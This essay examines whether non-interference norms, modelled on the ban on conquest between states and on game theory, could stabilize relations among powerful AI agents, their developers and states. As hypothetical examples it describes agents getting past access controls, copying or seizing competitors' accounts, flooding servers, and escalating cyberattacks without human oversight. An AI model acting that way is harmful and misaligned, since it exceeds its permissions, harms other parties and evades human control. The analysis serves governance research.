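# Could non-interference norms stabilize a world of many powerful AI systems?

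## What non-interference would mean for AI systems

A non-interference norm is a shared rule that actors do not enter, seize, damage or coerce what lies inside another actor's boundary. A boundary separates what an actor controls by right from everything else. It may be a national border, a firewall, or the list of permissions that determines which files a program may open. The most familiar example of such a norm is the agreement among states, since 1945, not to take one another's territory by force. Whether a similar norm could keep the peace among powerful AI systems, and among the companies and governments that own them, is now a practical question because these systems increasingly act on their own. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. It can log in to websites, send messages, run code and spend money.

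Several developers now deploy such agents, and the agents meet in shared systems that none of the developers controls. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo from September 2026, warns that current risk management is not equipped for these encounters. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes a case in which agents are spread across the open internet, each serving its own user, with no "collectively shared protocol, norms, or mechanism for resolving disputes", and does not classify it as a society.

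### Norms, laws and walls

Political scientists largely agree that a norm is a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity, the definition given in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink 1998). Norms carry a sense of "oughtness", so actors who break one meet disapproval and usually feel a need to explain themselves. A violation therefore does not prove that no norm exists. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States, which kept explaining why it had to go on using land mines in South Korea and would have had nothing to explain without a norm against them.

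The legal scholar Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, compares four constraints on behavior: law, norms, markets and what he calls architecture, meaning the physical world as people find it or build it. Governments punish breaches of law and communities punish breaches of norms, in both cases afterwards, while architecture such as a wall prevents the act itself. On the internet, code can do the same, as when a site demands a password. *Regulation by Software* (2005), a reply to Lessig, accepts that nobody can ignore a software barrier but adds that such barriers can fail suddenly. An AI agent needs no norm against interference while access controls keep it out. The norm starts to matter once the agent has found a way past those controls or is capable of making one.

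Rules between states are hard to classify in this scheme. Many are written law, but Finnemore and Sikkink note that the international system has no direct capacity to punish violations. The rules therefore depend on much the same things as norms do.

The most important of those things is what each party expects of the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people prefer to conform to a norm only if they believe that others will conform and that others think they ought to. If either belief disappears, people can stop conforming, which may be part of why long-standing norms sometimes collapse abruptly. No one can simply amend a norm the way a legislature amends a statute.

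A developer could train an AI agent to respect boundaries regardless of what other agents do. For that agent, the rule would be more like a moral principle than a social norm. But the developer's willingness to keep training it that way would still depend on whether competitors train their agents to take whatever they can.

### Taking, coercing and entering

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* defines sovereignty as supreme authority within a territory. It also means that outsiders may not interfere with how the sovereign governs, and their recognition protects a state roughly as a no-trespassing law protects private land. People who invoke sovereignty in this sense often treat three rules as one, though each forbids something different.

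One non-interference norm is a rule against taking what belongs to others. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids members "the threat or use of force" against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence". The article covers more than conquest, but its core is the territorial integrity norm, which bars states from using force to alter borders. In *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, Zacher (2001) traced the norm's growing acceptance since 1945 and the marked decline in forcible changes of territory over the same period.

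Non-intervention is a rule against coercion, and it binds states toward each other through custom. Writers often cite Article 2(7) of the UN Charter for it, which bars intervention in "matters which are essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". That article restrains the United Nations itself, not its members, and it allows enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which lets the Security Council act against threats to peace. The International Court of Justice described the customary rule in 1986, when it ruled on American support for the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and on the mining of Nicaraguan ports. The Court conceded that the Charter does not spell the principle out, but held that intervention is wrongful when it uses coercion over choices that a state may make freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. It called coercion "the very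 essence" of the wrong. Criticism and persuasion do not meet that test, and the Court added that a state may normally stop trading with another when it likes.

The third rule is against entering without consent, and a state can break it without coercing anyone. The International Court of Justice judged the mines by where they lay, reasoning that a mine in another state's port violates that state's sovereignty over its waters. But the rule itself permits some entry. Foreign ships, for example, have a customary right of innocent passage through territorial waters on their way to and from port.

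The invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows that states can keep one of these rules while breaking another. In *Territorial integrity and the war on terror*, the geographer Elden (2005) points out that the American and British governments promised to protect Iraq's territorial integrity while they prepared to occupy the country. They meant its borders, which did survive. Elden concludes that "territorial integrity" means both the preservation of borders and the inviolability of what lies within them, and that these two meanings were increasingly in tension.

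Entry without consent, coercion and taking can also be separated among AI agents. An agent that copies a competitor's customer list and changes nothing has entered without consent, but it has not coerced anyone or deprived the competitor of the list. An agent that floods a competitor's server with requests until the competitor drops a bid has coerced it without entering. An agent that changes the passwords to a competitor's account and keeps the account has taken something. A looser definition, which counts any hindering of another agent's goals as interference, would also cover offering a lower price, and no workable norm can forbid that.

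The rule about entry is probably the hardest of the three to carry over, because it is unclear whose consent counts. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) defends a delegation principle, under which users should ordinarily be entitled to reach online services through agents they have authorized, and a platform that restricts those agents should have to point to concrete or reasonably expected harms. An agent that uses a shop's website against the shop's wishes is trespassing if the shop's consent is what counts, but under the delegation principle it may be within its rights, rather like a ship in innocent passage.

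### Who the parties would be

The parties to a non-interference norm could be individual agents, the companies that build or run them, or states that hold powerful AI. For agents, the norm would govern conduct inside shared systems, such as whether one agent may stop another's process or overwrite its files. For companies, it would govern what they train, instruct and permit their agents to do to other firms. Between states, the stakes include survival. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study the fear that the United States might use AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way across every lever of power and to keep that ability indefinitely. They call it "trampling" when a country uses such an advantage to threaten another country's survival. They think it is far from clear that the advantage is even possible, but the fear of it could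 still do damage.

These levels overlap. An agent normally has an owner. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) knew of no software agent that set its own goals without some overall goal from its developers. Foreign governments may also associate a company with its home state. Patell and Guest note that the Pentagon has awarded contracts worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power. A promise by Washington not to interfere might therefore reassure nobody if American companies kept breaking into foreign networks, even on their own initiative.

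However, supporting an actor does not automatically make the supporter responsible for what that actor does. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice found too little evidence to attribute the contras' acts to the United States, which had trained, armed and equipped them. It judged American conduct, including the mining of Nicaragua's harbors, separately. An AI company could make a similar defense if a customer used its agent against a competitor.

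### Stability and its five conditions

To stabilize a world of many powerful AI systems, a non-interference norm should give no party an advantage from crossing a boundary first, survive small violations, and outlast shifts in the balance of power.

Patell and Guest worry that a state that expects a rival to gain overwhelming power may attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. Small violations are also dangerous, because each party's restraint depends on the others', and every unanswered violation gives them a little less reason to hold back. But violations need not destroy the norm. The International Court of Justice remarked that trespasses against non-intervention were "not infrequent" and upheld the principle anyway.

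An arrangement can be stable in this sense without being fair. Colonies that became independent generally kept the borders their rulers had drawn because, as Elden explains, governments preferred flawed borders to the disorder of redrawing them. A non-interference norm for AI would likewise leave computing power, data and accounts with whoever happened to hold them when it took effect.

Five conditions follow, and a norm that fails any of them badly is unlikely to stabilize much:

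1. The parties can draw the line. Each has to know, before it acts, on which side of a boundary an action falls. Territorial integrity is itself a vague term, as Elden observes, and land is the easy case.

2. Someone can detect a crossing and attribute it, which means establishing who carried out the act and who is responsible for it. Lessig pointed out in 1999 that an internet address has no necessary link to a person. The Cooperative AI Foundation now asks for standard agent IDs and registries of models, partly to make attribution possible.

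3. Someone is able and willing to punish. The victim may be too weak, and then everything hangs on third-party enforcement, punishment by actors who were not the victims. Even states have limited rights here: the International Court of Justice found no right of collective armed response to acts short of an armed attack.

4. The rule survives a power shift, an expected change in relative strength that makes present promises hard to believe. Patell and Guest describe the problem plainly. An aggressive state could feign restraint, wait until it had the decisive advantage, and then break its word.

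5. Exceptions do not swallow the rule. Self-defense, rescue and invitation can each sound reasonable. But a new exception, if enough states come to accept it in principle, can change the law itself, as the International Court of Justice warned. In 1949 it had refused to recognize a right to enter another state's territory to secure evidence, in part because such a right "would be reserved for the most powerful States".

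All five are matters of degree, and strength in one can partly make up for weakness in another. For instance, good access controls prevent some crossings, so there are fewer to punish.

### How far the example of states carries over

States are a natural first comparison because they are powerful actors that have long lived under rules with no government above them. But AI agents differ from states in ways that affect all five conditions.

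An operator can run a thousand copies of an AI agent or relaunch it under a new name to shed its reputation, neither of which is possible for a state. Shutting down one copy punishes no one if the operator can launch another. A flaw in one copy is probably present in all of them, so many copies may violate a norm at the same time. But a developer that fixes the flaw can also fix it in every copy.

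AI systems also act fast. Governments that suspect a violation can protest, investigate, consult their allies and go to the Security Council, and the delay gives people time to calm down. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes how a defensive cyber agent might learn that active defense works better than passive defense. Without human oversight, an exchange with an attacking agent could then escalate into a series of cyberattacks with physical consequences. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants containment that works automatically and as fast as the AI systems act. That may be necessary, but another machine would then decide whether to punish.

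AI systems also have no fixed territory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the modern state with a wandering tribe, whose authority is not tied to any particular piece of land, and an AI agent is more like the tribe. It may run on a rented server, inside one firm's software, with a second firm's data and a user's credentials, and each of those parties has some claim over what it does. An agent's permissions are divided by subject, so a better comparison might be a member of the European Union, which is sovereign over its defense but not over its trade policy.

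These differences matter more at some levels than at others. Evidence about states should apply least well to single agents, many of which exist for one task and have no future dealings to lose. It should apply better to companies, which last longer and have assets that a court can reach. It should apply best between states with powerful AI, because the historical record describes the same actors. Even there, Patell and Guest argue that a state's behavior while others can still constrain it may reveal little about what it would do once they no longer could.

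## Game theory: when respecting a boundary pays

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other parties choose. A model specifies only the options and the payoffs, so the same model can describe two butterflies, two governments or two AI agents. A party that respects boundaries on principle will leave others alone whatever the payoffs are. The models can show when a party that cares only about its own payoff would do the same. This depends on a few quantities, and AI could change several of them a great deal.

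### Hawks, doves and owners

The standard model of a fight over property comes from biology. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) analyzes a contest between two animals that want the same thing. An animal playing "hawk" fights until it wins or gets hurt, while one playing "dove" makes a show of force but retreats if the other side fights. Suppose winning the prize adds V = 4 to an animal's payoff and losing a fight subtracts C = 10. Two hawks each win half of their fights, so each averages (4 − 10)/2 = −3. Two doves settle without fighting and average 2 each.

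| Payoff to a player that... | if the other fights | if the other yields |
|---|---|---|
| fights | −3 | 4 |
| yields | 0 | 2 |

A hawk does very well among doves, but a dove among hawks does better than the rest, because it gets 0 while they get −3. The population settles where both do equally well, which happens when the share of hawks is V/C, here 40%. Everyone then averages 1.2, although they would all get 2 if nobody fought. Biologists call this mix evolutionarily stable, because a rare newcomer with a different strategy cannot do better and spread. The argument applies wherever successful strategies get copied, whether through genes or, for instance, by companies imitating whichever AI agent earns the most.

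Now suppose that one animal in each contest already holds the prize, that both know which one it is, and that each animal is the owner half of the time. Animals fight when they are the owner and yield when they are the intruder. Two animals that follow this rule never fight each other. The owner gets 4 and the intruder gets 0, for an average of 2. A hawk that invades this population still gets 4 as owner, but as intruder it fights the owner and gets −3 on average, so its overall average is (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5. A dove would average 1. Since both do worse than animals that follow the rule, the rule is stable without outside enforcement. Animals also average more under it than they did in the mix of hawks and doves.

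The ownership rule is stable only if losing a fight does more harm than the prize is worth. If C is only 3, two hawks average 0.5 instead of −3, and a hawk among rule-followers averages (4 + 0.5)/2 = 2.25. This is more than the 2 that rule-followers average among themselves, so hawks spread until everyone fights and averages 0.5.

The opposite rule, in which intruders always fight and owners always yield, is also stable. An owner who stands its ground meets an intruder who won't back down, and with C = 10 it would have done better to leave. Maynard Smith and Parker found that contests of this kind typically have two stable conventions, each the reverse of the other. Owners often have more to lose, because they have explored their territory and settled its borders with the neighbors, so the choice between the two conventions is not completely arbitrary. In one version of the model, a population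 that began by ignoring such differences evolved toward the rule that favors the side with more at stake, and never toward its opposite.

Still, nobody can work out from the payoffs alone who counts as the owner. A file on a shared server might belong to the agent that created it or to the agent that last edited it. Either rule could prevent fights, but a mixture of the two would not, because both agents would sometimes think they were the owner. With C = 10, each side loses an average of 3 when that happens. If it happens in more than 16% of contests, the ownership rule yields less than the 1.2 that animals get with no rule.

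Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, accepted the mathematics but pointed out that V and C depend on the rule itself. Where everyone respects ownership, a winner keeps its territory for a long time, so V rises. An animal without a territory has almost no chance of breeding, so it loses very little by dying in a fight, and C falls toward zero. The rule therefore removes the condition that made it stable. Grafen called this the desperado effect, and it arises when territories last, animals can't breed without one, and vacant ones are rare.

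A convention can last if those who lose out now are likely to gain later. Speckled wood butterflies hold patches of sunlight that may vanish within two hours, so a butterfly without a patch can expect to find one soon. A rule that the older animal wins can also last, because the young will be old one day. But a non-interference norm that froze the present distribution of computing power and data would be more like a system of long-term territories. A state or company with no other route to those resources would have little reason to respect others' control of them.

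### Repeated dealings

The animals in this model meet as strangers, but parties that keep dealing with each other can punish a violation later. Suppose that crossing a boundary brings a one-time gain g, after which the others stop cooperating, and that this costs the violator l in every later round. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a party puts on the next round compared with the current one. It reflects both patience and the chance that there will be a next round. The later losses add up to lδ + lδ² + lδ³ and so on, which equals lδ/(1 − δ). Respect therefore pays as long as

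g ≤ lδ/(1 − δ).

If the gain is 5 and the loss is 1 per round, δ must be at least 5/6, or about 83%. A party that cares less than that about the next round will cheat. Weak detection raises this threshold. If others have only an even chance of tracing the violation, the expected loss halves and δ must be at least 10/11, or about 91%.

The victim must also survive to punish the attacker. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagined two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Repetition can't help them, however long they expect to live, because whoever is shot can't retaliate. The condition likewise does not protect against an attack that eliminates its victim, unless someone else steps in.

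### When power is about to shift

A party may also break the peace because it expects to become weaker. Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of three periods. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning all three prizes, and the war reduces each state's payoff by 0.1. From the second period on, one of them will have almost no chance of winning a war. That state expects 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4 from fighting now. It therefore attacks, because waiting would get it at most the first prize, worth 1. After that, the rising state could demand everything, since the declining state could no longer credibly threaten war.

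Both states would do better by agreeing to split all three prizes evenly, which would give each 1.5. But the rising state will want to break that deal once it is strong, and no authority can enforce it. Fearon used a model of this kind, with endless periods, to explain preventive war. In his account, the declining state fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even though it need not fear an invasion and the two states agree about their relative strength and understand each other's motives perfectly.

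Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Roughly, the states fight when power shifts in a single period by more than the bargaining surplus, the difference between what there is to divide and what the two sides could secure by force. The pace of the shift therefore matters as well as its size. Suppose that the declining state's chances fell to 30% in the second period and did not reach zero until the third. In the second period it could still expect 0.5 from fighting, so the rising state would have to concede that much, and waiting could bring 1.5 in total. The declining state would end up just as weak as in the original example, but it would no longer have a reason to attack.

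Doubt has a similar effect. If the declining state sees only an even chance that the shift will happen, waiting can bring it 1.45, slightly more than war. Patell and Guest rely on this kind of uncertainty when they argue that the United States could reassure its rivals. A rival may doubt that AI can deliver a decisive advantage, that America is on course to get one, or that America would use it to destroy other states. By contrast, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence. In the model, whether the declining state does better by waiting depends on how sudden and how certain the shift looks to it.

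Fearon noted that a rising state may also gain by giving away or limiting some of its new strength, because this can prevent an attack on it. Proposals for AI powers to commit themselves to restraint follow the same logic.

### Small seizures

A norm can also erode without a war. Suppose a boundary protects ten items worth 1 each, and the victim loses 3 by retaliating. The victim can credibly threaten a thief who takes all ten, but not one who takes a single item, because it would lose 3 to save 1. The thief can then return and take the rest one at a time.

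A victim that expected at least three more thefts would do better to retaliate at once, if that ended them. The thief therefore wants to look as though it will stop. *Salami Tactics* (2021) models this as a choice between two rivals. One may attempt a fait accompli, taking a limited gain without consent in the hope that the other will accept it instead of escalating. The other accepts the loss if the harm from retaliating would outweigh the present and future influence it expects to save. Since World War I, states have gained territory far more often through faits accomplis than through coercive threats. The tactic is most attractive when retaliation is damaging, the seizure is easy to carry out and hard to reverse, and the aggressor can hope for further gains while the victim has little fear of further losses. Aggressors can influence these conditions, for example by claiming that private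 citizens acted on their own.

In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Schelling thought that a child must have invented the tactic of eroding a commitment in small steps. A child told to stay out of the water sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up, then wades, and soon the parents are calling out not to swim too far. Schelling argued that this works because every commitment has a threshold below which it isn't enforced. No government starts a war because a few drunken soldiers wander across its border, so an aggressor can probe below the threshold and call it an accident if anyone objects. With AI agents, that excuse would be harder to dismiss because many intrusions really would be accidents.

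Peace can even depend on the victim giving way. Powell describes a model, also by Fearon, in which each piece of territory a state gains makes it stronger and leads it to demand more. If each piece shifts the balance only slightly, the victim never fights but concedes a little in every round, and the aggressor always demands the most the victim will accept. War becomes possible when one piece shifts the balance abruptly, as a mountain pass might. An administrator's password could have the same effect on a computer network.

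One remedy is to make the punishment as small as the offense. If the victim lost only 0.5 by punishing a theft of 1, it could punish every theft. Schelling suggested another remedy, acquiring a reputation for occasionally overreacting. That seems a poor idea for automated systems, because the other side's system might overreact as well.

### Who pays for punishment

A weak victim needs help, and those who could help may prefer to leave it to someone else. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this problem with 20 agents. An agent that breaks the norm gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. Any agent that sees the violation may punish it, in which case the violator loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. A single punisher is therefore enough to leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. The group would gain if one agent gave up 2 points to prevent a loss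 of 19, but the punisher bears the entire loss of 2 and saves itself only 1 point for each violation it prevents.

Because successful strategies spread in the simulation, and agents that never punish do better than those that punish, Axelrod concluded that the norm would collapse. He then added a metanorm, under which agents also punish those who saw a violation and did nothing, and reported that this could prevent violations if the starting conditions were favorable enough. *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) rebuilt the model and ran it for much longer. With Axelrod's own numbers the metanorm failed most of the time in the long run, and the starting conditions made no difference.

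Third-party enforcement may still work. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* lists circumstances in which other models have solved the problem, including reputation, voluntary participation and networks in which agents deal mostly with their neighbors. In *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, Sasaki and Uchida (2013) replaced fines with exclusion from the shared benefits, and found that this can sustain cooperation even when excluding someone takes resources and sometimes fails. Exclusion leaves more for everyone who remains, so the excluder also benefits. In a shared system for AI agents, this would favor shutting a violator out over attacking it.

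Punishment works only if those who face it respond. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports simulations in which language models decided how much to contribute to a common pot, then could pay to punish one another. Costly punishment sustains cooperation among people, but it did not increase cooperation among the models, whatever their size. The models also hardly retaliated. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and what it dealt out in the next stayed between −0.13 and +0.12. If other agents behave like these, punishing them is unlikely to cause escalation but also unlikely to deter them, so a penalty would have to influence the company that trains or deploys them.

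### Copying, speed and readable code

Copying reduces C, the loss from being beaten in a fight, because an operator can replace an agent that loses. If C falls from 10 to 3 while the prize stays at 4, the prize exceeds the loss and the ownership rule is no longer stable. The remedy would be to make the loss fall on someone who has no backup, such as the operator. For a copy made for a single task, δ, the weight it gives to future rounds, is also close to zero. Its developer does care about the next round, but others can use that to discourage violations only if they can trace the copy to the developer.

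Speed gives agents more reason to respect boundaries only if others also detect violations faster. Suppose a violator gains 5 in every round until the others notice, and loses 1 in every round afterwards. If they notice after one round, δ must be at least 5/6, as before. If they take ten rounds, it must be at least 0.98. Fast agents fit more rounds into a day. This brings δ closer to 1, but it also gives a violator more rounds of gains before anyone notices. If detection still takes a day, the two effects cancel out.

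Speed may also give an advantage to whichever side attacks first. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1. Each wins a war with probability 0.7 if it attacks first and 0.3 if the other does, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Each state then needs at least 0.6 of the prize to prefer peace, and no division gives both that much. Fearon doubted that this often causes war by itself, because the European powers had lived at peace with the same weapons until July 1914. He thought it more plausible that a first-strike advantage makes other disputes harder to settle. His evidence would not apply if AI tools made surprise attacks far more effective within a few months, because states would not have a long record of peace with those tools.

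Parties could do much better if they could read each other's code. When C is 3, both parties in the hawk-dove game fight and get 0.5 each, although they would get 2 each if both yielded. Suppose each party writes a program to play for it, and each program can read the other before choosing. One possible program yields if the other program is identical to itself and fights otherwise. When both parties use it, each gets 2. A party that switches to any other program faces a fighter and gets at most 0.5. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium because neither party gains by changing its program. It gives the parties reason to cooperate even if they are strangers who meet only once.

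The test for identical code is brittle, because two programs that differ by a single comment would fight. A more tolerant program could cooperate whenever it can prove that the other one will. Such proofs are feasible for short programs but much harder for large neural networks. A program equilibrium also can't hold a party to less than it could get by fighting. With C = 3, a party that knows it will always be the intruder gets 0 under the ownership rule and 0.5 as a hawk. Like Grafen's desperados, it would choose to fight, even if everyone could read its code.

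Real parties also have reasons not to open their code. In 1904 Japan's military was stronger than Russia believed. Fearon argues that Japan could not correct the mistake because Russia had no reason to take its word, and revealing its war plans would have made winning harder. An AI developer that shows its model to a rival may likewise reveal how to attack it. The rival also has to trust that the model it sees is the one in use and that nobody will retrain it later.

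Learning the other side's true intentions sometimes makes war more likely. In Powell's account of the 1930s, British leaders were at first unsure what Hitler wanted, and they became readier to fight as they grew more certain. Readable code would prevent wars caused by misunderstanding, but it might hasten wars that start because one side understands the other correctly.

### What the models leave out

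The numbers in this section are illustrative. Nobody has measured what an AI agent loses in a fight or how much weight a developer gives to the next round, and Grafen thought such quantities very difficult to measure even in animals. The models are more useful for showing the direction of a change's effect, for example that an ownership rule weakens when agents lose less in a fight.

Most of the models also treat each party as a single decision-maker. Powell shows that a government may choose a war that is bad for its country because victory would help it stay in power. With an AI system, the developer, the customer and the agent may each have different payoffs.

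More than one outcome is often stable. Under the repeated-game condition, respect for boundaries can last, but constant intrusion can last just as long because parties that expect it have no reason to hold back. Which outcome a population reaches depends on where it starts, which the condition doesn't cover.

*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. So even a well-specified power-shift model can identify a dangerous situation but cannot predict whether it will end in war.

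It is also hard to check the models by watching who backs down. Grafen observed that an animal looking for a territory will provoke several owners and retreat from each, to find the weakest before it fights in earnest. To an observer, these repeated retreats would look like respect for ownership.

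## The historical record: how the ban on conquest arose, was enforced and weakened

States made most of the change from routine conquest to respect for one another's borders between 1919 and 1975. They did so through a series of promises, several of which failed as soon as someone tested them. Game theory does not explain how states make such a change.

### From colonial lines to a general rule

When Spain's American colonies became independent in the early nineteenth century, the new republics took the lines between Spain's provinces as their borders. Lawyers call this principle *uti possidetis*, Latin for "as you possess". *The Territorial Integrity Norm and Interstate Territorial Claims* (Hensel and Frederick, 2017) traces the later ban on conquest to it. In hawk-dove terms, the principle was a convention about who counts as the owner, and it gave each republic a border it did not have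 to fight for. But Spain had drawn its lines vaguely in deserts and jungles, and treaties did not always stop governments that wanted more territory. Chile, for example, took Bolivia's entire coast in a war that began in 1879.

The League of Nations extended the promise beyond one region. Under Article 10 of its Covenant of 1919, members promised to "respect and preserve as against external aggression" one another's territorial integrity. President Woodrow Wilson had insisted on the article, but many American senators disliked it because it might oblige the United States to defend foreign borders, and the country never joined the League. In the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, governments renounced war as an instrument of policy. More than 60 states eventually joined, but the pact contained no penalties and left open who would own land that a state seized in violation of it.

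Japan broke both promises in 1931, when its army began to occupy Manchuria, in northeastern China. Neither the League nor the United States was willing to fight. Instead, the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, announced in January 1932 that the United States would not recognize any arrangement made in violation of the 1928 pact, and the League's members soon took the same position. Under this policy, known as non-recognition, other states refuse to treat a seizure of territory as lawful. It did not stop Japan, which left the League and kept Manchuria until its defeat in 1945.

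Governments also gave up on non-recognition when it became inconvenient. Britain recognized Italy's conquest of Ethiopia in 1938, hoping to keep Mussolini away from Hitler. But a government that keeps refusing recognition can preserve a country's claim to independence for decades. The United States never recognized the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, and it let their diplomats continue working in Washington until the three countries regained independence in 1991.

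The UN Charter's ban on force, adopted in 1945, did not settle whether a state could keep land it took while fighting lawfully, such as in self-defense. The victors of the Second World War had just moved several borders. The Soviet Union kept eastern Poland, and Poland took over German land to its west. An essay in Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, describes how later decisions filled this gap in the Charter. In 1970 the General Assembly declared by consensus that no state may acquire territory through the threat or use of force, and that other states must not recognize such a gain as legal. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded that the rule applies even if the force was arguably lawful.

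By then African governments had made a similar commitment. Colonial powers had drawn Africa's borders with little regard for who lived there, so almost every new state had some reason both to want a neighbor's land and to fear losing its own. In 1964 the members of the Organization of African Unity pledged to respect the borders they had at independence. Somalia and Morocco, which both claimed land from their neighbors, objected. When Somalia invaded Ethiopia in 1977 to take a region where many ethnic Somalis lived, it found little support in Africa. Ethiopia drove the Somali army out with Soviet weapons and Cuban troops.

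Hensel and Frederick found that most treaties on territory before the mid-1960s prohibited only violent transfers, while most later ones called for complete respect for a fellow member's territorial integrity. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly all of Europe declared the continent's frontiers inviolable but allowed states to change them peacefully and by agreement. The act was not a treaty, and the Soviet government wanted it mainly to secure the borders it had gained in the Second World War.

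### Who made the rule, and for whom

In Zacher's account, the territorial integrity norm emerged between 1919 and 1945, gained acceptance by 1975 and has since become part of international institutions. By his count, territory changed hands in 80% of territorial conflicts between 1815 and 1917, but in only 30% of those between 1946 and 2000.

Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, argues that the history of the ban starts earlier. Between 1815 and 1914 European states conquered no land from one another's formally established colonies, although they had often fought over colonies in the eighteenth century and kept fighting over land in Europe. The old "right of conquest" only gave a state authority over territory it had already conquered, and many jurists denied that such a right existed at all.

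The main difference between Europe and the colonies, in this account, was nationalism. In Europe a government could justify a war as a way to unite its nation, but Europeans did not think this justification applied to colonial borders. They also had practical reasons for restraint. Small groups of settlers and officials feared that a war among Europeans would encourage the people they ruled to revolt, and free trade let a country profit from places it did not govern.

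European powers extended this restraint only to states they accepted as peers. They respected the borders between their colonies but denied that the people living there had any sovereignty. In 1856 the great powers promised to uphold the territorial integrity of the Ottoman Empire, but they did not regard it as fully "civilized", and European states went on taking its land by force. This double standard is what Goettlich means by an etiquette of thieves.

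Two crises came close to breaking it. In 1885 Russian troops defeated an Afghan force near Panjdeh, where earlier agreements had left the border vague. Britain controlled Afghanistan's foreign relations and had promised to defend it, so the clash nearly started a war between Britain and Russia. But Russia denied that it had entered Afghan territory and did not claim Panjdeh by right of conquest. A joint commission went on surveying the border, and Russia gave up other land to keep Panjdeh. In 1898 a small French expedition faced a much stronger Anglo-Egyptian force at Fashoda, on the upper Nile. Both governments argued at length that the place was legally theirs, and the British commander was cordial to his French counterpart. France eventually withdrew.

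Fashoda is weak evidence for a norm, since the two sides had never agreed on a border there and France was in no position to fight. The absence of colonial conquest also depends on leaving out the United States, which took the Philippines and Puerto Rico from Spain in 1898. Goettlich excludes it because it was not a European state. The European colonial rivals fought no wars against each other while those rivalries were active, so they had few opportunities to take each other's colonies. When a general war came in 1914, colonial officials tried to keep Africa out of it and failed.

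Still, the case is a warning for AI. The governments or companies with the most powerful systems could leave one another's networks alone while seizing everyone else's. This arrangement might prevent a war between them for decades, and anyone who studied only its members would think a non-interference norm had succeeded.

The legal scholars Ingrid Brunk and Monica Hakimi place the decisive change after 1945. According to *The Prohibition of Annexations is Foundational to the World Order*, Vanderbilt Law School's summary of their work, the ban on annexation took its final form in the decades after the UN Charter, when newly independent and non-aligned states pushed for self-determination. Brunk and Hakimi distinguish it from the ban on war, which governs when a state may fight rather than who owns the land afterwards. In *Professor Monica Hakimi on Territorial Conflict and International Law*,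 a Columbia Law School interview, Hakimi adds that decolonization in the 1950s and 1960s made the ban on annexation absolute.

The ban was not quite absolute in practice. India took Goa from Portugal by force in 1961, and most countries came to accept this because they saw Portuguese rule there as a remnant of colonialism. Goettlich treats Goa as one of a few such cases, all of them colonial enclaves, and contrasts it with Indonesia's conquest of East Timor, which few states recognized.

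Much of the disagreement is about what counts as the norm. Goettlich is right that it existed in the nineteenth century if any effective limit on conquest counts. But a rule that protects every state equally can hardly have existed while Europeans were dividing up Africa, and under that definition Brunk and Hakimi's dates fit better than 1945. Their account also explains why the norm had the support of so many weak states, which had little hope of conquering anyone and good reason to fear conquest. Similarly, a small company with its data on rented servers would have more to gain from a non-interference norm than the owner of the servers.

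### Why it held

Zacher credits both interests and ideas for the ban on conquest. Their effects are hard to separate because American power, nuclear weapons, trade and decolonization all spread at about the same time after 1945.

If states mostly refrain from conquest because they have come to believe it is wrong, their promises should be associated with better behavior. Hensel and Frederick measured the strength of the norm by counting treaty promises and compared it with territorial claims from 1816 to 2001. As broad promises to respect territorial integrity became more common, states raised fewer new claims against each other, and fewer claims ended in conquest. But promises that prohibited only violent transfers were associated with more new claims. Neither kind made states clearly less likely to threaten or use force over an existing claim. An earlier study by Hensel and colleagues found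 that general support for the norm predicted peace better than the promises of the two states in a dispute, which suggests that states respond more to outside pressure than to their own commitments.

Hakimi gives American military power much of the credit for the ban's success. The United States guaranteed the security of dozens of countries in Europe, Asia, the Americas and the Middle East. It fought many wars itself but did not annex land in operations such as those in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya. American power explains a good deal about the countries under its protection but less about Africa, where most states kept their borders without an American guarantee. If Hakimi is right, the ban is only as reliable as its guarantor, and no power has so far taken on a comparable role for AI systems.

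Nuclear weapons made war between great powers so dangerous that few pieces of land could be worth the risk. But most of the world's borders lie between states without nuclear weapons, and Britain's nuclear weapons did not stop Argentina from invading the Falkland Islands in 1982. Nuclear weapons can also protect a conqueror. NATO governments armed Ukraine but did not fight for it, in large part because Russia might have used nuclear weapons.

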